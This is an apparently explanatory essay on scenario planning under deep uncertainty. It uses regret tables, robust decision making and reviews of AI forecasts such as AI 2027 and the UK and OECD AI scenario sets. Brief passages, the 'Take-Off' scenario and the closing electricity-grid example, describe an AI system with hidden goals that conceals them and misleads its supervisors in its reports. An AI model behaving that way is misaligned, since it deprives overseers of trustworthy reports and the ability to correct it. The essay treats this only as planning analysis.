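| Build everything now | +600 | +100 | −500 |
| Build in stages | +400 | +150 | −100 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same future. If demand doubles, the best result is 600, so building in stages has a regret of 600 − 400 = 200. If demand halves, the best result is 0, so building everything has a regret of 0 − (−500) = 500.

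| | Demand doubles | Demand stays level | Demand halves | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Build in stages | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Build nothing | 600 | 150 | 0 | 600 |

A company that wants to minimize its largest regret should build in stages. It can conclude this without having heard of motor buses, because the figures are the same whether passengers leave for buses, bicycles or a rival tram line. Wack's team used regret similarly in 1973, when it wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

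The answer depends on including a fall in demand. Without that last column, the largest regret would be 50 for building everything and 200 for building in stages, so the company would build everything. A team that writes only growth scenarios will make this mistake no matter how many it writes.

Building in stages can earn less on average than building everything at once. Suppose demand will either double or halve, and p is the probability that it halves. Building everything earns 600 − 1,100p on average, and building in stages earns 400 − 500p. The two are equal when p is one third, so a company with good reason to think that halving is less likely than that will do better on average by building everything. Staging can also let a competitor move first. Chermack and colleagues describe work by Smit and Moraitis that combines scenarios with game theory to weigh this risk against the value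 of waiting, using examples such as a staged airport expansion.

Lempert and his colleagues at RAND apply the same reasoning to far more futures in a method called robust decision making. They designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Analysts run a computer model thousands or millions of times with different values for the uncertain quantities. They then look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across most of these futures. The strategy they find is often one that changes as new information arrives.

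If the tram company tried ten values each for passenger numbers, fares, wages and the price of electricity, it would have 10,000 possible futures. The analysts might find that building the whole system does badly mainly when passenger numbers fall by more than a quarter within ten years. The company would then know to watch passenger numbers, and people who disagreed about the future of trams could still agree to build the first stage.

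Groves and colleagues tested part of this approach in workshops with managers, technical staff and elected officials of a water agency in Southern California. According to the European Environment Agency, participants compared ordinary scenarios, probability forecasts, and scenarios that analysts derived from many computer runs. They rated the computer-derived scenarios the most useful for choosing between plans but also the hardest to understand and explain. Ordinary scenarios were the easiest to understand but gave less of the information planners needed. The workshops collected opinions about the methods and did not test the results of using them. The European Environment Agency found no study that had later checked whether organisations that used scenario analysis ended up with more robust strategies.

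### What planning by effects misses

A plan that survives a halving of demand may not survive a larger or faster change. Makers of horse harness eventually lost nearly all their customers. Speed matters because building in stages limits losses only if the company learns of the fall in demand before it has paid for the later stages. If demand held up until all five stages were complete and then collapsed, the company would lose more than if it had built everything at once, because building in stages costs more in total.

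The method is also limited to quantities that planners already track, which do not include the activities that people later invent for a new technology. In the table, the tram company considers fewer passengers but not a new business. All its choices concern how much track to lay, so it might save its money without thinking of buying motor buses. Similarly, a newspaper in 2000 could have prepared for its advertising income to halve without realising that its readers would soon carry a device on which it could reach them at any hour.

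New dangers are even harder to include. A hospital in 1890 could have tested its plans against twice as many patients or half as much money, but neither test would have led it to protect its staff from X-rays, which injured many of the people who first worked with them. Planners can partly address this by describing effects more broadly. The hospital could have asked what it would do if some new equipment harmed its staff, and decided to record injuries and withdraw the equipment quickly. These are sensible precautions against any unknown hazard, but they help only after someone has been hurt, and they would not have led the hospital to use lead screens.

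Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on the decision. It is false for the tram company's choice of how fast to build, since the company only needed to consider a large fall in passengers. It is true for a city that has to write traffic laws, license drivers or design junctions for motor cars, because officials cannot do these things without thinking of the car.

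## What this means for scenarios of advanced AI

Stefan Michel, a professor of management at the business school IMD, has applied the critics' conclusion to AI, but for a different reason. In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), he argued that too many technologies interact with AI for anyone to write useful scenarios about it. The four premises concern technologies that planners have not thought of.

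### Michel's count of combinations

Michel listed 24 technologies relevant to the development of AI, including quantum computing, robotics, blockchain and 5G networks. He used ChatGPT to calculate how many ways they could interact and got 16,777,239. Since no company can follow that many combinations, he advised companies to give up scenario planning and learn about AI by using it.

The figure is slightly wrong. There are 2^24 = 16,777,216 ways to choose a group from 24 technologies, including the empty group and 24 groups of one. An interaction needs at least two technologies, which leaves 16,777,216 − 1 − 24 = 16,777,191. You get ChatGPT's answer by adding the 24 single technologies instead of subtracting them.

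Correcting the number does not affect Michel's argument, but most of these combinations do not matter to a planner. A typical combination contains about a dozen of the 24 technologies, and hardly anyone needs to know how smart cities, blockchain and ten others would all affect one another. There are only 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2), so a team that spent five minutes on each would finish in 23 hours.

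Planners have also coped with far more factors. The six MBA students who planned for health education in Africa started with 81 and still produced scenarios. A scenario team chooses a few futures that would affect its plans in different ways and ignores the rest. Michel thinks this works when there is one critical uncertainty, such as the oil price at Shell. But he acknowledges that many other developments affected the oil price, and Shell's planners had to study them before they could write useful scenarios.

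Michel also wants scenarios to be likely, a reasonable standard for forecasts but not for scenarios. He claims that forecasts are impossible because AI depends on technologies that improve exponentially, but a steady exponential trend is among the easier things to extrapolate. The power of computer chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts were most accurate in computing. The difficulty is that a small error in the estimated growth rate produces a large error in the forecast after a few years.

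His argument shows that planners have limited attention and must choose from a long list of technologies. It does not show that AI lies outside their knowledge, since he could name all 24 technologies. If a twenty-fifth technology turned out to matter most, checking every combination of the other 24 would not reveal it.

### A single story about AI

The best-known AI scenario, "AI 2027", appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. During 2027 the company's systems progress from automating all coding to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. In *The AI 2027 Report*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call the story their "best guess" and say they based it on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. "AI 2027" is therefore closer to a forecast told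 as a story than to a set of scenarios.

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a story made 20 independent claims and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that he thought specific hypotheses were valuable even when a particular one was unlikely. The story's overall timeline was close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the median outcome when they began writing.

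Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021 with a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which covered the next five years of AI. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by a co-author of the later scenario, says he got nearly everything right and lists three exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

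Two of these errors were about dates, and both times events moved faster than Kokotajlo expected. The third was about a consequence, the kind of prediction that George Wise found least reliable in American forecasts from 1890 to 1940. But this evidence is weak because it comes from a colleague's summary in a post promoting their next project. The summary doesn't include a count of the predictions, so readers can't use it to calculate a hit rate or measure what Kokotajlo left out.

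### Sets of scenarios from governments and institutes

Governments have mostly preferred several shorter scenarios. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how people use it, and how countries cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those it considered implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The government published the results in 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

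The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. The team made job losses a separate uncertainty and scored all six from 1 to 5, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. It again wrote five scenarios:

- In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but cheap and freely available models spread widely and criminals exploit them.
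- In "Augmented Growth", progress continues and people stay involved in most work.
- In "Transformation Economy", progress continues and AI replaces a large share of office workers.
- In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all intellectual tasks, and the leading system has hidden goals that its operators do not detect.

Other organisations have used different designs. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) uses a standard scenario matrix that crosses the pace of AI with workers' readiness for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", or loss of progress and investment, to an intelligence explosion. It borrows methods from Shell, RAND and climate research.

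*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, presents four scenarios based on expert interviews and extrapolations of how long a task AI can complete. The research group METR measures this "time horizon" by how long the task takes a human expert. For software, the paper starts from 137 minutes, the length of task that AI completed half the time, and notes that this length had been doubling about every seven months.

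| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

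In "Progress Continues", eight doublings take 56 months and raise the task length from 137 minutes to about 35,000 minutes (137 × 2^8). That is about 580 hours of human work, equal to about 24 days around the clock or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks.

"Progress Accelerates" shows how much can depend on one assumption. If the first doubling of task length takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The formula would then give an infinitely long task, which is meaningless, and the team stopped extrapolating at one month. Hobbs and colleagues admit that their 10% is fairly arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 with 30%, in 2034 with 3%, and by 2037 with no acceleration.

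All these teams started from AI, so they could not omit it as the National Intelligence Council omitted hand-held devices from its scenarios in 2000. The relevant form of premise 1 is that teams may consider only familiar versions of AI. "Take-Off" and "Progress Accelerates" count against this, because both include systems that nobody has yet built. But both teams reached those systems by speeding up a trend they already knew.

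### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their AI 2027 scenario with events so far. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something they expected after 13 months would take 20. A July 2026 update reportedly gave a preliminary figure of about 75%.

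The table gives six of their predictions and the outcomes they reported.

| Type | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Capability | The time horizon for coding follows a published curve | Growth was at 66% of that pace, but the curve contained an error; it was at 104% of the pace in the underlying model |
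| Spread | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Spread | AI personal assistants appear but struggle to attract wide use | Both happened |
| Consequence | AI speeds up AI research by a growing amount | The speed-up was behind schedule |
| Consequence | Chatbots cause no unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023–24 | Unclear, because the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting |

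Revenue, a rough measure of adoption, grew faster than predicted, while the best coding score rose much more slowly than predicted. This reverses the pattern of the mobile phone, whose makers knew what it could do but badly underestimated how many people would buy it. The prediction about AI research did poorly mainly because its starting point was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

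The coding score may also be a poor test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a flawless programmer who hadn't seen the expected answers might have scored only about 84%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and their method left room for judgment. They averaged the results within each category and then across categories, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. A simple average of all the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative. This choice made their record look worse, so it doesn't suggest bias in their own favor.

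The descriptive predictions are harder to check. One reader pointed out that the graders reported a lead of zero to two months for the top American company without naming it. The reader also thought the prediction of "frequently" updated models was too vague to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that one prediction, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was easy because it was already true when they published it.

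The scenario's most dramatic prediction, a rise from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, remains untested. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. A good record on 2025 provides some evidence about the speed of the trend, but little about whether progress will accelerate so sharply.

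Some of the predictions for 2026 can already be checked. "AI 2027" has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion that year. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, revenue is again higher than in the scenario, while valuation is lower.

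Predictions about capability may be harder to grade. In a model consistent with the story, AI completes coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, even at 50% reliability, so researchers might be unable to tell whether the prediction came true.

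### How the scenario sets have held up

It is possible to check whether the present still falls within the range of a set of scenarios, but not to grade the set by how often it was right. When the Government Office for Science reviewed the uncertainties behind its 2023 scenarios three years later, it decided that they still captured the main questions, although it rewrote all the scenarios and added a more optimistic one. This is mildly encouraging for the method, because AI had changed greatly in that time. But the same office wrote both sets, and uncertainties as broad as "capability" and "security" are unlikely to go out of date.

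The OECD scenarios became outdated faster. The Government Office for Science cites a METR estimate that in February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper, AI could complete 12-hour software tasks half the time. That is three times the task length in the "Progress Stalls" scenario for 2030. Even in "Progress Continues", AI would take about 17 months from the scenario's starting point to reach 12 hours.

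The OECD team used information up to October 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. According to the British office, the time horizon grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. This is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or one doubling about every three months. The team therefore erred by extending a known trend too slowly. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues explicitly allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a planner who used the task lengths in their lowest scenario would be preparing for AI weaker than what already exists, at least in coding.

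### Whether experts expect too much or too little

Forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual top score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that forecasters overshot. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on difficult benchmarks than those who expected it later.

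The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and forecasters with strong records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

Both findings can be true because they concern different people and questions. People who volunteer to forecast AI benchmarks are probably more enthusiastic about AI than a panel of experts chosen to represent a range of views. Neither finding suggests that experts as a group always underestimate or always overestimate technological progress.

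Bold predictions for a single year have often failed. The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* scores forecasts by named people. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the post rates as mostly false. An AI researcher gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In September 2026, however, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. If the claim holds up, the forecaster may have been wrong mainly about the date, which matters less in scenario planning than in betting.

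### In what sense advanced AI is unfamiliar

Some parts of advanced AI are closer to current experience than others, though critics often describe all of it as wholly outside experience. AI that carries out long tasks on its own already exists, but it is still unreliable outside some kinds of work. A planner can try it and read about what it costs, as a planner in 1899 could with the motor car. But no planner has experienced an economy in which such systems do most office work.

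Some capabilities that AI systems lack may come from combining existing techniques. For example, AI systems have trouble learning from experience after release. In "Progress Continues", developers work around this by combining models that can consider very large amounts of text at once, databases of important facts, and frequent retraining, all of which already exist. A scenario team could have described the result without expecting a scientific breakthrough, much as a planner in 2000 could have described a telephone connected to the internet.

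If combining these parts does not work, developers may need a principle that nobody has yet discovered. The last such advance was arguably the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. A planner in 2015 could not have described it but could have imagined a program that writes essays. Hobbs and colleagues treat future breakthroughs the same way. In "Progress Accelerates", AI learns continually, as people do, but the description does not specify how.

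The history of the atomic bomb suggests that planners can sometimes do better than this. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. He knew what structure the process would need but not which material would sustain it. He offered the patent to the British government for safekeeping, and the War Office turned it down.

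People who write about AI doing AI research can describe a process in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but they do not know whether any real system will sustain it. In the OECD's calculations, growth keeps accelerating if each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, and gradually slows if each takes 30% longer. A team can write a scenario for each case without knowing which ratio is right.

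Premise 3, that no method can add what planners do not know, is most convincing for AI that is far more capable than people. Hobbs and colleagues include a "Superintelligence" variant in which AI performs intellectual tasks that people cannot perform at all. They can say that such tasks might exist, but they cannot give an example that a planner could use. A scenario could still include recognisable effects, such as the loss of most office jobs or a government's dependence on a foreign AI system, but it could not describe the AI's inventions in any detail, and those might matter more.

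### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main argument for a gradual future in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to adopt those products. Better methods do not remove the limits on product development or adoption. Hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and a better model does not change their procedures or liability rules.

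Electric motors are a precedent for slow adoption, since American factories took about three decades to switch to them and rearrange their machines. If AI follows this pattern, planners will have time to observe its effects and adjust, and scenarios based on earlier technologies will be reasonably good guides.

Adoption so far offers some evidence for each side. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release and 800 million by October 2025. After passing 100 million, its user numbers grew over four times as fast as mobile phone subscriptions had. But only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Individuals can start using a chatbot in a minute, while companies have to decide what to trust it with and who is responsible for its errors.

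In the AI Futures Project's argument, an AI company can use its own systems to write code, run experiments and design better systems, which can then speed up the next round. This does not require the whole economy to adopt AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence of slow adoption is therefore more relevant to how quickly the resulting systems would affect everyone else, and does not settle whether AI research itself could accelerate.

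Faster coding alone can speed up research only so much, though. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.8 of its original time, so research is 1.25 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would make it only 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. The other 60% of the time goes on deciding what to try and waiting for computers to run experiments. The full feedback loop would require AI to speed up those parts too, or developers to find ways of making progress with fewer experiments.

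Measurements of the speed-up vary widely. Hobbs and colleagues describe trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which AI assistants helped programmers complete tasks 26% faster. METR's trial with experienced programmers found that AI tools available in early 2025 slowed them by about 20%, although the programmers believed the tools had helped. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was a doubling of coding speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo think this implies much less than a doubling for research as a whole, because computing power is limited. In the "AI 2027" scenario, research runs 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

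Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The figure also does not directly measure a feedback loop, because a model can lead work without making it faster. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's role in research is barely changing.

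*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post critical of "AI 2027", predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly frightening will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in a meaningful way. Like the scenario it criticises, the post gives a date, so readers can check it against events, though they may still disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" self-improving.

Serious forecasts of advanced AI still vary widely. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a demanding definition of human-level AI, and experts who assumed it would arrive this century gave a median date of 2050. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone, was 2029 when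 he graded his scenario, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the four OECD scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. The scenarios range from a plateau near the 2025 level of capability to systems that broadly surpass people. This breadth is a good reason to use scenarios, because a plan based on the median could fail badly at either end.

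### Futures missing from the current sets

A set of scenarios can cover a wide range of AI capabilities but only a narrow range of futures. In the Government Office for Science's set, AI spreads at least moderately in every scenario where it becomes highly capable. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would be used more, because reliability creates trust. It also accepts that laws, costs or organisations could keep adoption low even if AI were highly capable.

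That omitted combination is close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The British team knew about it and left it out, much as the invented tramway committee of 1895 rejected a city with many cars and poor streets. A department that used only the five published scenarios might prepare for weak AI that few firms use and strong AI that most firms use. It would have no plan for expensive systems that outperform civil servants in tests but hardly any office has managed to use.

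To find such gaps, Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose writing one set of scenarios for AI and another for the society around it, then combining each AI scenario with each social one. Four of each would give 16 combinations. They argue from history that timing can matter as much as the technology. If physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, governments would have faced it during the Great Depression and the rise of Hitler, with very different results. A planner could ask what "Take-Off" would mean during a financial crisis or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The proposal is sensible, but it adds to the planners' work, and they would still have to choose which combinations to develop.

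With AI, as with motor cars, whether a scenario set fails because it leaves out the decisive technology (premise 4) depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A finance ministry that relies on income tax can test its budget against a large fall in wages without first deciding whether chatbots, robots or a recession would cause it. It needs to know how far and how fast wages might fall, and the OECD's experience suggests it should include faster changes than the recent trend implies.

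A government deciding whether to let AI run part of the electricity grid needs a more specific scenario than a sudden loss of power. It could test the grid against a power loss without considering AI, and might then buy backup generators. It would also need to consider a system that conceals its goals and misleads its supervisors in its reports, as the leading system does in "Take-Off". Officials who had considered only power cuts would have no particular reason to install independent sensors or to keep engineers who could run the grid by hand.
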